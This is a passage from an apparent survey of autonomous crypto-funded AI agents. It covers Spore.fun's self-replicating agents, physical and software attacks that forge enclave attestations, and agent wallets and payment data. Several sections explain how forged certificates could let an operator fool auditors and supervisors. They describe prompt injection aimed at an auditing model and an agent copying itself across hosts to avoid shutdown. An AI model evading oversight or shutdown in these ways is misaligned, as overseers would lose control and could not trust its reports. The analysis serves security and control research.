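Trading bots known as snipers did much of the early damage. Pump.fun sells a new token at a price that rises as people buy, so whoever buys first pays least. Snipers watched the wallets that funded new launches and bought the first tokens in the same block as the launch, which left ordinary buyers little to gain and drained money from the new agent. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out "Generation 1". They count the original agent, which survived, as part of that generation, so they probably mean the first attempts to launch offspring.

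The developers responded with a patch that spread an agent's money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had touched least. This hurt legitimate buyers of the other six, who complained of a "pre-announced rug", a reference to the "rug pull", in which a token's makers abandon it once people have bought in. In the next version, the agent launched candidates one at a time, dropped any with suspicious early trading, and published a token's address only when the buying looked natural. People wrote both defences in response to losses that the agents' own software had failed to prevent. Neither arose by mutation, though Hu and Rong describe this as an evolutionary arms race.

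In the best-known episode, Adam and Eve, two agents with identical settings, disagreed about a developer's proposal to add "community DNA", traits suggested by people, to their offspring. Adam posted that it wanted no "human-interaction features" in its descendants, while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then wrote up the disagreement as two sets of rules. Adam's descendants would launch on Pump.fun without protection from snipers, accepting many deaths for the chance of a few big successes. Eve's would take proposals from people, cap how much any one person could put in, and reserve fixed shares of the treasury for trading liquidity, running costs and the parent's profit.

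Hu and Rong conclude that different experiences, stored in memory, turned two clones into founders of rival political economies. This is possible, since memory was the main difference between them. But a language model can also give different answers to the same question by chance, and there was only one Adam and one Eve. A better test would have put the question to many copies of each agent, some with their memories swapped. The two economies were also largely Tong's elaboration of two posts, and both family lines died out within months.

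Every mention and reply an agent received went into its memory and influenced its later posts. According to the developers, trolls found that if they repeated an insult often enough, the agent would start repeating it.

The results are rather discouraging for open-ended evolution. The number of new agents per generation rose from two to six, then fell to four and one before reproduction stopped. This looks much like Tierra and Avida, where an early burst of evolution also stalled, although the likely cause here was a lack of buyers rather than a lack of new adaptations to discover.

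### What the market rewarded

Spore.fun's agents mostly posted memes, price announcements and replies, which anyone could read for free. People bought the tokens hoping to resell them for more, so the price depended on how many other buyers they expected. Tong argued that an agent that makes money must have strong "DNA", meaning effective strategies and decisions. This would be reasonable if the agents had been selling something, because a business that covers its costs has usually persuaded customers that its product is worth the price.

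Hu and Rong accept that hype influenced survival more than any trait in the agents' design, and the timing of the purchases makes this hard to dispute. One developer told them the market was "so hot" that speculators bought Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they existed. Neither agent had yet had time to show any skill. 0xjs, though hopeful about the idea's future, also called the project mainly a hype token.

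Adaptation requires that traits passed from parent to child affect which children survive. Agents that survived by being funny could have met that requirement, because attention can be a resource for evolution even if the agents do no useful work. But at Spore.fun, an agent's prospects depended heavily on whether it launched during a boom and whether snipers noticed it. With 13 descendants, nobody could separate the effect of a better posting style from luck. The only agent to survive was the original, which people had designed and which had no parent. It also had the advantage of novelty, which its children could not inherit.

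The agents' wealth was fragile for the same reason. At the end of December 2024 the original agent's holdings were worth $4.3 million, a little over a tenth of the value of all SPORE tokens, and in May 2025 the share was still about a tenth. Since the agent had kept 10% of the SPORE supply at launch, most of its wealth was probably in SPORE. An agent in this position has to sell its own token to pay rent, and every sale pushes down the price its survival depends on. Hu and Rong report that self-funding worked as designed, but they give no figures for what the agents paid for computing or raised by selling tokens, so it is unclear whether any agent broke even, or for how long.

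*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a later artificial-life experiment, also made its agents' survival depend on a budget. In the episodes it describes from the logs, the agents themselves changed strategy, moving from producing a lot of text to writing that only they could produce, and from broadcasting to building relationships. A few selected episodes cannot establish that these changes helped the agents survive. But they are the kind of change one would want from an agent under economic pressure, whereas at Spore.fun the clearest improvements came from the developers.

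### The people it still needed

People built Spore.fun's first agent, and people or their trading bots bought all the tokens that kept the agents solvent. Yet Spore.fun's first rule was that only AI may create AI, and Phala's customer page claims that the agents evolve "without human intervention".

Token holders could vote on what the next generation would be like, so the project is hard to describe as free of human intervention. In a post from around March 2025, Phala worried about "vote sniping", in which someone stakes a large number of tokens just before a vote closes, sways the result and withdraws them right after. It planned to use fully homomorphic encryption, which lets software calculate with encrypted data, to count votes without revealing them to other voters. This should stop people from reacting to each other's votes, but it would not make a speculator care about the offspring.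 Requiring voters to keep their tokens locked up for some months would probably address that problem more directly.

The agents rented enclaves on Phala's servers. Phala's *Real Code for Real dAGI* (2025) describes this arrangement in the same passage that calls the agents "entirely independent of human intervention". An agent with money could in principle move to another host, but Hu and Rong describe no agent that did. The developers could also terminate any agent at will with what Hu and Rong call a "killswitch".

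The agents also depended on X for their audience. X caps each account at 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer interface, and in April 2025 adopted a policy against "inauthentic" accounts. The original agent averaged only about 140 posts a day, so the cap was not a serious constraint. Suspension would have been much worse, because an agent whose income depends on attention can lose that income when a social network closes its account, even if its server and wallet are untouched.

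Some of this dependence was useful. Without the developers' patches, the experiment might have ended in its first weeks, and the killswitch let them stop an agent that was doing harm. Hu and Rong see a dilemma, because each rescue made the experiment less natural. The rescues are reassuring for anyone worried about control, because they suggest that agents of this kind could not last long in a hostile market without continued human help.

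### Silence, and a successor

SPORE peaked on 1 January 2025, one week after launch. CoinMarketCap records a new low on 21 November 2026, and a few days later the price was still 99.92% below the peak. Solana Compass puts the value of all SPORE tokens at about $60,000, roughly an eighth of what an agent once needed to reproduce, with less than one cent of trading in a day. It also reports that the agent has been silent on X since January 2026. The agent may have run out of money, the developers may have switched it off, or it may only have lost access to its account.

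*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) argues that an agent on a blockchain cannot die, only go bankrupt, and that anyone can revive it decades later by adding money to its wallet. The paper is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard from 2035 that would require every such agent to have a human owner and an heir. It presents Spore.fun as proof that the premise is already real, but Spore.fun supports the premise only in part. Although the wallet's balance would still be there decades later, the agent itself ran on rented machines, and adding money to the wallet would not restart it.

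In 2026, after Spore.fun's boom had ended, Conway Research released Automaton, open-source software for agents that are supposed to earn money, improve their own code and replicate. Its definition of an automaton includes "No human operator required" and "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Unlike in Spore.fun, survival does not depend on a token's price, so an automaton could in principle support itself by selling useful services. Automatons still depend on people for hardware. In the project's description, its creator, who goes by Sigil, reports buying more servers for Conway Cloud to provide "more homes for automatons".

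Agents that live on their earnings seem to be rare. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of projects combining AI and blockchains, sorted them partly by how autonomous they were. Agents that fund their operations through their own tokens and blockchain revenue fell into one of the categories with the fewest projects.

COAI Research's *Position* objects to Automaton, arguing that self-funding agents risk gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI systems take over economic and social roles. Spore.fun's results are somewhat reassuring, since its agents needed constant human help and nearly all of them failed within five months. They are also worrying, because the original agent acquired millions of dollars on paper within a week without doing anything especially useful. Hype or fraud may be an easier way for an agent to raise money than honest work, and a rule that it must pay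 or stop existing does nothing to discourage hype or fraud.

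## TEE.fail: what enclaves can prove and how they have been broken

Buyers of Spore.fun's tokens could hardly tell a capable agent from a lucky one. Companies whose agents hire other companies' agents face a similar problem. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that lets agents find and work with one another, each agent has an "Agent Card" listing its skills, network address and origin. Allen and colleagues point out that these cards are self-descriptions and ask who vouches for them. A developer can post a card to a public registry on a blockchain, which makes it hard to alter but no more accurate. Ratings from past customers help, but only after some customers have been harmed, and customers may never trace a leak of private data to the agent responsible.

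Allen and colleagues describe an enclave as a substitute for a promise to run certain code verbatim. People mostly keep such promises because breaking them can lead to a lawsuit or damage their reputation, and these threats may not work on an agent. An enclave lets a customer check an attestation certificate in advance instead of relying on a promise. But in 2025 researchers showed that someone with a suitable server and about $1,000 of equipment could forge such a certificate.

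### Auditing secret code

A program with a dangerous bug can still have a valid certificate. Customers who have the source code can look for the bug, but if the developer keeps the code secret, they see only its hash (the fingerprint in the certificate), which shows only whether the program has changed.

Developers often have a commercial reason to keep an agent's prompts and trading rules secret, since these may be what they sell. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish some facts about hidden code, but customers mostly want to know whether the code has vulnerabilities or mishandles data. Allen and colleagues consider such properties too open-ended to express in the formal terms these proofs require.

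They describe another remedy, in which a language model inside an enclave audits the code:

1. The developer sends the secret code to an auditing program in an enclave.
2. A language model there reads the code and gives it a score, taking account of known vulnerabilities, backdoors and unsafe outside software that the code relies on. The code never leaves the enclave.
3. The enclave issues a certificate that contains the score and the hash of the code.
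4. The agent runs in an enclave too, and its certificate contains the hash of the code that is running.
5. The customer checks both certificates and compares the hashes.

Suppose the auditor gave code *c* a score *s*, and the agent ran code *c′* to produce output *y*. The first certificate ties *s* to H(*c*), the hash of *c*, and the second ties *y* to H(*c′*). Nobody can feasibly construct two programs with the same hash, so if H(*c*) = H(*c′*), the score applies to the program that produced *y*. The developer can publish the hash without revealing the code.

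This is an elegant way to let a customer rely on an inspection without seeing what the auditor inspected. But the audit doesn't cover everything that determines an agent's behaviour, which depends on its model and memory as well as its code. If the code calls a model on someone else's server, as TEE_HEE's did, the auditor can examine the call but not the model. A false note added to the memory store after the audit leaves the hash unchanged. Any update to the code changes the hash, so each update requires a new audit.

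Allen and colleagues leave open how reliable such audits are and how to make them catch backdoors in code written to pass them. Models are already good at finding accidental flaws. The survey mentions that Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities on its own. Catching a dishonest developer is harder. Customers have to know what the auditing program does before they can trust its scores, but if its code and model are public, the developer can run a private copy and revise the agent until it passes. The secret code could also contain text aimed at the auditing model, another case of prompt injection. Keeping the auditor's instructions secret would make cheating harder, but customers would then have to trust whoever wrote them.

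Even a perfect auditor would be useless if the customer could not trust the two certificates.

### Three attacks in 2025

In autumn 2025 researchers announced three ways to defeat server enclaves by attaching a device to the server's memory. KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap and then extended it to newer machines. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the later work. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026) gives further details of both; it is a post by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses enclaves. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected generations of its Xeon server processors.

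The attacks involve Intel's SGX, which isolates a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolate a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory chip.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Enclaves affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
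| Machines | Servers with DDR4 memory, including 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon with DDR4 memory | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 memory |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What failed | Confidentiality and integrity of protected memory | Secrecy of the keys that sign certificates | Secrecy of those keys on Intel machines, and of other keys on Intel and AMD machines |
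| Systems concerned | Cloud servers in general | Secret, Phala, Crust, IntegriTEE | BuilderNet, Phala's Dstack, Secret, Automata |

Chuang and colleagues used second-hand parts, and they report that previous research had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and, for TEE.fail, control of its operating system. These would be difficult for a burglar to get, but the server's owner already has both, and the makers of TEE_HEE and similar agents wanted to shut the owner out.

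On Intel machines, TEE.fail yields the key used to authenticate a machine's certificates. Chuang and colleagues extracted it from a fully updated machine and could then sign certificates for programs that were not running in an enclave. Intel's checking procedure gave these forgeries its highest rating, "UpToDate". According to the Ritual employee's post, one forgery passed even though its fingerprints were nonsense. An attacker who extracts one such key, even from their own machine, can issue certificates describing any program. Customers cannot recognise these certificates as forgeries unless they know which processors to expect.

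The attack can also extract secrets from a particular enclave, but only if the attacker has access to that machine. Secret, a blockchain that runs confidential smart contracts, stores the same master key in the enclave of every computer that validates its transactions. Chuang and colleagues extracted one computer's key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. They also extracted a signing key from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. The key was for ECDSA, a signature scheme that Bitcoin and Ethereum also use to authorise payments. They didn't attack an agent's wallet, but a wallet key stored the same way would probably be no safer.

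The result for Dstack matters more directly to agents, because TEE_HEE ran on it. Chuang and colleagues report that a forged Intel certificate defeats the guarantees of every application that relies on Dstack. They also presented another computer's Nvidia graphics processor certificate as their own, and ran a language model chat interface without enclave protection while the checks still succeeded. A company serving a model could use a forged certificate to read the prompts or swap the model, even though running the model in an enclave was supposed to remove the need to trust that company.

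Smart contracts use Automata's software to check Intel certificates, and a forged certificate passed on Automata's test network. According to the Ritual employee's post, the projects that lose guarantees as a result include ElizaOS, the agent software (then called Eliza) that Spore.fun used. Several of Automata's customers add their own checks, such as lists of approved programs or network addresses, so the damage varies by project.

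BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, handles millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could see customers' orders and trade ahead of them without detection. Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had tested a copy in a laboratory. The live system accepts only operators in approved cloud data centres and checks their network addresses as well as their certificates. This is a fair defence of BuilderNet, but it amounts to admitting that certificates alone would not have been enough.

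### The chipmakers' answer

The chipmakers did not dispute the findings. Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to a 2021 document stating that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity against attackers with physical access. It therefore declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, and took the same position on TEE.fail a few weeks later. AMD said it plans no mitigations for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), because SEV-SNP is not meant to protect against physical attacks. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks from its protections, according to the news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

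The SGX enclaves on Intel's older PC processors used stronger encryption, in which the same data looked different each time the processor wrote it to memory. Current server enclaves encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time, and both WireTap's successor and Battering RAM exploit this. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel discontinued the older design partly for performance. According to Chuang and colleagues, the change raised the memory an enclave could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Large language models need that space, so the weaker encryption helps make it practical to run them in enclaves.

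Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the encryption on existing processors with an update. For some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, Intel recommends an optional integrity mode on its 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks like theirs to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the bank knows who guards the building and mainly wants protection from software and other tenants. It suits blockchain networks much less well when they let anyone with a valid certificate join, since that person may keep the server in a garage. Chuang and colleagues observe that many such projects adopted enclaves to avoid trusting the operator, and dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work. Phala claimed that even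 hackers with physical access could not tamper with TEE_HEE, which went beyond what Intel had promised.

In December 2025 AMD released firmware updates against another attack that requires physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as outside the threat model (the attacks a product is meant to withstand) and the updates as an additional layer of defence. AMD was apparently willing to defend against an attack it had not promised to stop, where firmware could help.

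### Proving where the machine is

Since nobody can repair the processors, companies have turned to proving who has custody of them. *TEE Anchor* argues that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026, and proposes having organisations endorse enclaves instead. Chuang and colleagues describe two similar measures. A network can require evidence that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre or, more strictly, accept only particular processors known to be in safe places.

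Large cloud companies differ in how much evidence they provide. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compared them around the middle of 2026:

- **Google** did not sign a statement that a standard TDX or SEV-SNP machine was in its data centres. Since it publishes its start-up firmware, someone could run the same firmware at home and obtain a certificate that looked just like one from Google. A more restricted service, Confidential Space, did come with Google's signature.
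- **Microsoft** signed such a statement for its Azure cloud, but customers could not confirm that the underlying software matched the source code it had published.
- **Amazon** signed a single, simple certificate for its Nitro enclaves. These do not encrypt memory, so they offer no protection from an Amazon employee with physical access.

Two projects aim to provide the missing evidence for other hosts. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let any hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor would give it a new identity and invalidate the old statement, which should help with recovery after keys are stolen. Intel had published the specification but not the tools. Proof of Cloud, whose backers include Phala, Secret and Nillion, sends people to verify that a provider has a given machine. It was already operating, but its public register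 could not yet be searched, and sending someone to check every processor is hard to scale.

Every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to, and none proposed to stay open to anyone with a valid certificate. Secret admitted machines on Microsoft's cloud automatically and required approval for others.

One reader of the Ritual employee's post asked whether the advice amounted to "we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS", the three large cloud providers. The employee replied that those companies can provide physical custody today, but conceded that the danger from governments remains. The reader's objection is fair, because the enclave was meant to remove the host from the parties a user must trust, and these measures put the host back. Still, a named company with guards and a reputation to lose is a better host than a stranger, and tampering with a server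 in a guarded building requires several people, any of whom could expose it.

The post's argument about governments is partly speculative. It cites national security letters, which are secret demands for records. The US government issued over 11,000 of them in 2023, but a demand for records is different from an order to tamper with a server. The post also suggests that Intel and AMD may keep copies of their processors' root keys, which a government could demand. It offers no direct evidence, though Allen and colleagues note that enclave users assume no such copies exist.

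According to the post, running an agent on more hosts can improve integrity but weakens confidentiality. If the hosts run the same program and compare results, one honest host is enough to expose tampering. But every host with a copy of a secret is another place from which someone can steal it. An agent that copies itself and its wallet key to five hosts to avoid shutdown gives five owners a chance to take the money. Splitting the key into shares avoids this but is slower.

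Flashbots also supports the Trustless TEE Initiative, which aims to develop open hardware that resists physical attack. The Ritual employee expects this to take years.

### Software attacks in 2026

Physical security does not stop attacks that the host carries out in software. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a malicious host can read and change the memory of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, and forge its attestation reports, without touching the hardware. The attack succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked*).

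AMD accepted responsibility for this flaw. Its notice, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10 and lists updates AMD has released or plans to release. The notice covers only some Zen 5 products, and the score assumes that an attacker can compromise integrity but not confidentiality. That assumption seems inconsistent with the researchers' finding that they could read any part of the victim's memory.

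Two more papers describe weaknesses in SEV-SNP. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) made the security processor that SEV-SNP relies on write values chosen by the attacker. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found that letting one processor core run two tasks at once, a common performance feature, undermines SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees. Intel's products have software flaws too, including TDXdown, a flaw in TDX that Intel rated only 2.5 for severity.

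Software flaws are usually less serious than physical ones in the long run, because the manufacturer can fix them. A certificate includes the version of the machine's firmware, so a customer can refuse any machine that lacks the fix. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how this safeguard can fail. It describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys. Someone with that secret could presumably certify an outdated machine as up to date, and installing the update afterwards would not make the secret confidential again.

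Severity scores are a poor guide to these dangers. In slides for a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sardar (2026) listed scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several enclave attacks, and 7.5 for another that needs no physical access. WireTap and TEE.fail had no score because they had no entry in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A company that checks only that catalogue would miss these two attacks, which let a server's owner forge certificates on fully updated machines.

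### Weaker control, weaker oversight

These attacks can give a human operator access to accounts that an agent supposedly controls alone. Whoever holds the machine may be able to copy the wallet key and spend the money, or take the password and post in the agent's name. With a forged certificate, a person could also present an ordinary bot as one that nobody controls. A certificate like TEE_HEE's, which came from a TDX machine, is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed in October 2024, unless readers also know where the machine was and who had access to it.

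A recovery procedure that the developer builds in and announces, such as TEE_HEE's timed release of its passwords, is a much better way to keep control of an agent than an attack like TEE.fail. If an agent in an enclave began to do harm, its host could perhaps use the attack to extract the keys and secure the agent's money instead of merely cutting the power. That might appeal to someone worried about agents that nobody can stop. But the attack works for whoever has the machine, who may be a thief or a careless hosting provider rather than the person responsible for the agent.

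The same weakness affects proposals to supervise agents with enclaves. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), a working paper from the NetX Foundation, proposes a separation of powers for businesses made up of agents. One branch sets the rules, another carries out tasks inside attested enclaves, and a third checks the results before anyone acts on them. Enforcement agents collect hardware-signed logs, a separate institution imposes sanctions, and offenders can lose their deposits. The proposal, which Ruan illustrates with a hypothetical international payments system, depends on the signatures being genuine. A company that could forge them could run any agent and give the third branch a false log of good behaviour. It could also pass a model's audit of secret code by submitting an honest agent and running a different one. Spending limits enforced inside an enclave, which some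 agent wallets rely on, would also be at risk.

Attacks on enclaves may weaken oversight more than exclusive control. A developer worried about theft from an agent can choose a host with no interest in stealing, but a company that wants to mislead its supervisors may own the server and have unlimited time alone with it. A supervisor could require the agent to run in someone else's data centre, so that the company would at least need a second party's help to cheat.

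A supervisor can also look for evidence from outside the enclave. Repeating some of the agent's work on other machines might expose a substitute, but a mismatch would not prove much because language models often give different answers to the same request. Payments are easier to check. If an agent pays from a known address on a public blockchain, anyone can compare its log with the ledger, and a forged certificate cannot hide a transfer recorded there. The comparison would still miss payments from an address the supervisor doesn't know about.

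## Wallets sold for agents, and what the payment records show

Companies that sell wallets for agents now keep the main key from the agent, using the same kind of hardware as the enclave in which the makers of TEE_HEE protected an agent's key from people. Their customers want an agent that can pay for things without asking, but they also want to be able to overrule it and to lose little if someone hijacks it.

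Some of these companies also say that agents are already spending on a large scale. Many of the payments go through public blockchains, so anyone can count them. Several firms and researchers have done so, and they disagree about how many of the payments involve AI.

### Keeping the main key from the agent

MetaMask's *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* (2025) describes a wallet with two keys. MetaMask makes a widely used cryptocurrency wallet, and ERC-8004 is a standard for registering an agent's identity on a blockchain. The account key controls the money. The agent's program has only an agent key, which proves where a request came from but cannot sign a payment. A payment takes four steps:

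1. The agent's program describes the payment in a request and signs the request with the agent key.
2. A server passes the request to an enclave, which has no outside network connection and no permanent storage.
3. Code in the enclave checks the signature and compares the request with the spending policy.
4. If the policy allows the payment, the enclave signs it with the account key and returns the signature. The account key itself stays hidden.

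MetaMask suggests policies that cap each payment and the daily total, restrict the agent to approved contracts, tokens and networks, and slow down sudden bursts of activity. The enclave can also simulate a transaction before signing it, or wait for a person to approve anything unusual. A prompt injection that changes what the model requests can't change these rules.

MetaMask acknowledges that an enclave adds little without such rules. If the enclave signs anything the agent's program requests, the money is no safer than if the program held the account key itself. MetaMask wants these rules because agents are more likely than people to hallucinate and behave unpredictably. It rejected splitting the key among several machines because five machines take four to five seconds to sign together.

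The design includes a function for exporting the account key in a form that the agent key can decrypt. Once the account key has left the enclave, its holder can pay without any policy check, so the rules on exports matter more than any daily cap. The policy does apply to exports, and in another MetaMask product the developer can switch them off. A daily cap also requires a running total of the agent's spending. An enclave without permanent storage has to get that total from somewhere else, and MetaMask does not explain where. If the host supplied it, a dishonest host could supply an old total, much as in rollback attacks on an agent's memory. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail are also a risk if the host is untrustworthy.

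MetaMask now also offers a finished product, Agent Wallet, in which the agent works within limits that the user sets. The wallet simulates each supported transaction to show what it would do, then scans it for known threats. It blocks malicious transactions and holds suspicious ones until the user approves them. MetaMask insures eligible transactions that pass these checks for up to $10,000 a month.

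Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, sells agent wallets on a similar principle. Its infrastructure holds the key, and the user can cap what the agent spends in a session or a single payment. Coinbase also developed x402, the payment protocol most of these wallets support, and Base, the blockchain where most x402 payments settle. It runs the Bazaar, a catalogue of services agents can pay for. An agent that uses all of these depends on Coinbase at every step. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026), from a site that favours Bitcoin, objects that supposedly permissionless payments require trust in two companies, Coinbase and the stablecoin's issuer.

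TON, a blockchain with close ties to the messaging app Telegram, keeps the owner's and agent's keys separate without an enclave. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a wallet that is a smart contract storing the owner's address and the agent's public key. The agent's program generates its own pair of keys and keeps the private one. The owner then creates the agent's wallet from an ordinary TON wallet and deposits money. The agent can spend from its own wallet but not from the owner's. The owner can withdraw the money at any time, give the agent a new key, or set the key to zero, which deactivates the agent.

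Since the blockchain enforces these rules, the owner does not have to trust a host or a chip. However, the agent fully controls whatever is in its wallet, with no cap per payment or per day. TON warns that a misbehaving agent could spend the whole balance before the owner reacts, and advises depositing only what the owner can afford to lose. The contracts are a developer preview that nobody has formally audited, so for now TON recommends experimenting with them only on its test network.

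### What a spending limit is worth

Suppose a wallet holds $1,000 and someone hijacks the agent that uses it. If the agent has the unrestricted key, the thief can take all $1,000 in one transaction. If the wallet enforces a limit of $50 a day, the thief can take at most $150 in three days, and the owner still has $850. More generally, if the balance is *B*, the daily limit is *L*, and it takes *d* days for somebody to stop the agent, then

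$$\text{loss} \le \min(B,\ L \times d)$$

At $50 a day, the thief needs 20 days to empty the wallet, so how much the limit saves depends on how often the owner checks the account. If the limit resets at midnight, a thief who gets in at 11:55 p.m. can take $100 in ten minutes, and $200 instead of $150 in 72 hours, because that period can span four dates. A limit on spending in any 24-hour period prevents this.

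The owner of a TON wallet can get a similar result by depositing $50 a day instead of $1,000 at once. But unspent money will accumulate unless the owner withdraws it, and few people would keep up such a routine by hand.

All of this assumes that software outside the agent enforces the limit. A limit written only in the agent's prompt can be lost when the agent summarises its context, like the rule about the production database in Du's example.

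A spending limit is set in advance, whereas a circuit breaker pauses payments when spending departs from its usual pattern, as in MetaMask's suggestion that a person approve unusual activity. If an agent has a $50 limit but normally spends $2 a day, a thief could spend the full $50 without exceeding the limit. A breaker set to trip at five times the normal amount would stop the thief after about $10. However, a breaker needs a spending history for comparison, it will sometimes block legitimate payments on a busy day, and a patient thief can stay just below its threshold. It makes sense to use both, so that the limit caps any losses the breaker misses.

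Setting a breaker for an agent is harder than for a person. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, points out that agents make very many very small payments. With thresholds designed for human customers, an alarm based on payment size would almost never go off, and one based on frequency would go off almost constantly. Comparing the day's total and the list of recipients with earlier days would probably work better than examining single payments.

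Neither kind of control prevents a bad purchase within the rules. One request that MetaMask suggests for its Agent Wallet is to bet $100 on a rise in bitcoin with fivefold leverage. If bitcoin falls by about 20%, the user loses the $100 even though every check has worked correctly. The threat scan looks for malicious transactions, not unwise ones. An agent can also buy the same data repeatedly, or pay for an answer that is free elsewhere. If a false note in its memory replaces a supplier's account number, it can send the payment for a genuine invoice to a thief, unless the policy restricts it to recipients that a person has approved. Someone who only wants to disrupt the agent can make it waste its daily budget early in the day.

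A cap on payments can also miss transactions that move no money immediately. On many blockchains, a user can give a program permission to take tokens later. MetaMask's simulation therefore shows these approvals along with any balance changes.

### From "payment required" to settlement

Web servers answer every request with a status code, such as 404 for a page that doesn't exist. The web's standards have reserved code 402, "Payment Required", since 1997, but no payment system at the time could handle charges of a few cents, as FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) recounts. In May 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, which puts the code to use.

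Suppose an agent wants a piece of market data that costs three cents:

1. The agent's program requests the data from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer three cents to that address. A wallet with a spending policy checks the policy before signing.
4. The program repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
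5. A facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain side of the sale, verifies the authorisation and submits it to the network. It also pays the network fee, known as gas.
6. The token's contract moves the money, and the server sends the data.

The agent needs no password and no account with the seller. It also needs only one currency, because the facilitator pays the gas. That currency is nearly always the stablecoin USDC, which Hodge found made up 99.6% of the value settled. The facilitator relays only what the payer has signed, but it could refuse to relay a payment. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that a single facilitator handles 64% of x402 payments on Base.

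Hodge notes that the protocol has no step for a person to review the payment. A wallet can add one, and MetaMask's Agent Wallet prompts the user before it pays for a flight over x402. For a three-cent purchase, however, most users would find the prompt more trouble than the data is worth.

The agent's program and the seller's server exchange requests and replies directly, not on the blockchain. The blockchain records only that one address authorised a transfer of USDC to another and that a third address submitted it. It doesn't record what the seller delivered, or whether the buyer was a language model, a simple script or the seller itself.

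### ChatGPT Wallet and payment by card

OpenAI chose payment cards for ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched in November 2026. The money stays with the bank or card company, and a third party, the card's issuer, authorises each charge and can decline it. Cards also come with spending limits, and issuers look for unusual spending and can stop it, using controls that banks have been refining for decades. The cardholder, whom the issuer has identified, can dispute a charge afterwards, whereas a buyer who pays over x402 and receives useless data can only ask the seller for a refund.

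Cards are too expensive for very small purchases. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, puts the minimum fee for a card payment at 30 cents, while the x402 payments that Hodge counted averaged 26 cents. A 30-cent fee hardly matters on a $300 flight, but it would raise the price of three cents' worth of market data to 33 cents. A card is therefore probably better for a person who wants an assistant to shop for them, and x402 is better for a program that buys data thousands of times a day.

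The two systems have some ties. Visa and Mastercard are among the 40 members of the foundation that has overseen x402 since July 2026. Visa also contributed to the Machine Payments Protocol, a rival to x402 from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo. In its first few weeks, from mid-March 2026, the protocol settled about $25,000 in some 115,000 transactions, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*.

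Card payments leave no public record, so outsiders cannot count what ChatGPT users' agents buy. Most published evidence on agents' spending comes from x402 because its payments are publicly visible, and that evidence may miss much of what agents buy in ordinary shops.

### 138 million payments

The best-known figure comes from Chainalysis, which analyses blockchains for banks and governments. In its report on the North American cryptocurrency market, published on 14 October 2026, Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Grigera Naón reported the findings in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026), and *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gives the total as about 138.5 million. More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. According to FintecDaily, the largest category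 was inference, where the buyer pays for a language model's answers, followed by data and search.

Chainalysis does not test whether a payer is an agent. Grigera Naón explains that the company studied x402 because Coinbase built the protocol for commerce between agents, so Chainalysis treats use of the protocol as evidence of an agent. Others do the same, including Dune, which runs a widely used blockchain database. Its documentation, *Agentic payments*, classifies every x402 settlement as a commercial payment between businesses, with "high" confidence.

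Other counts vary a good deal, partly because they cover different networks and periods:

| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
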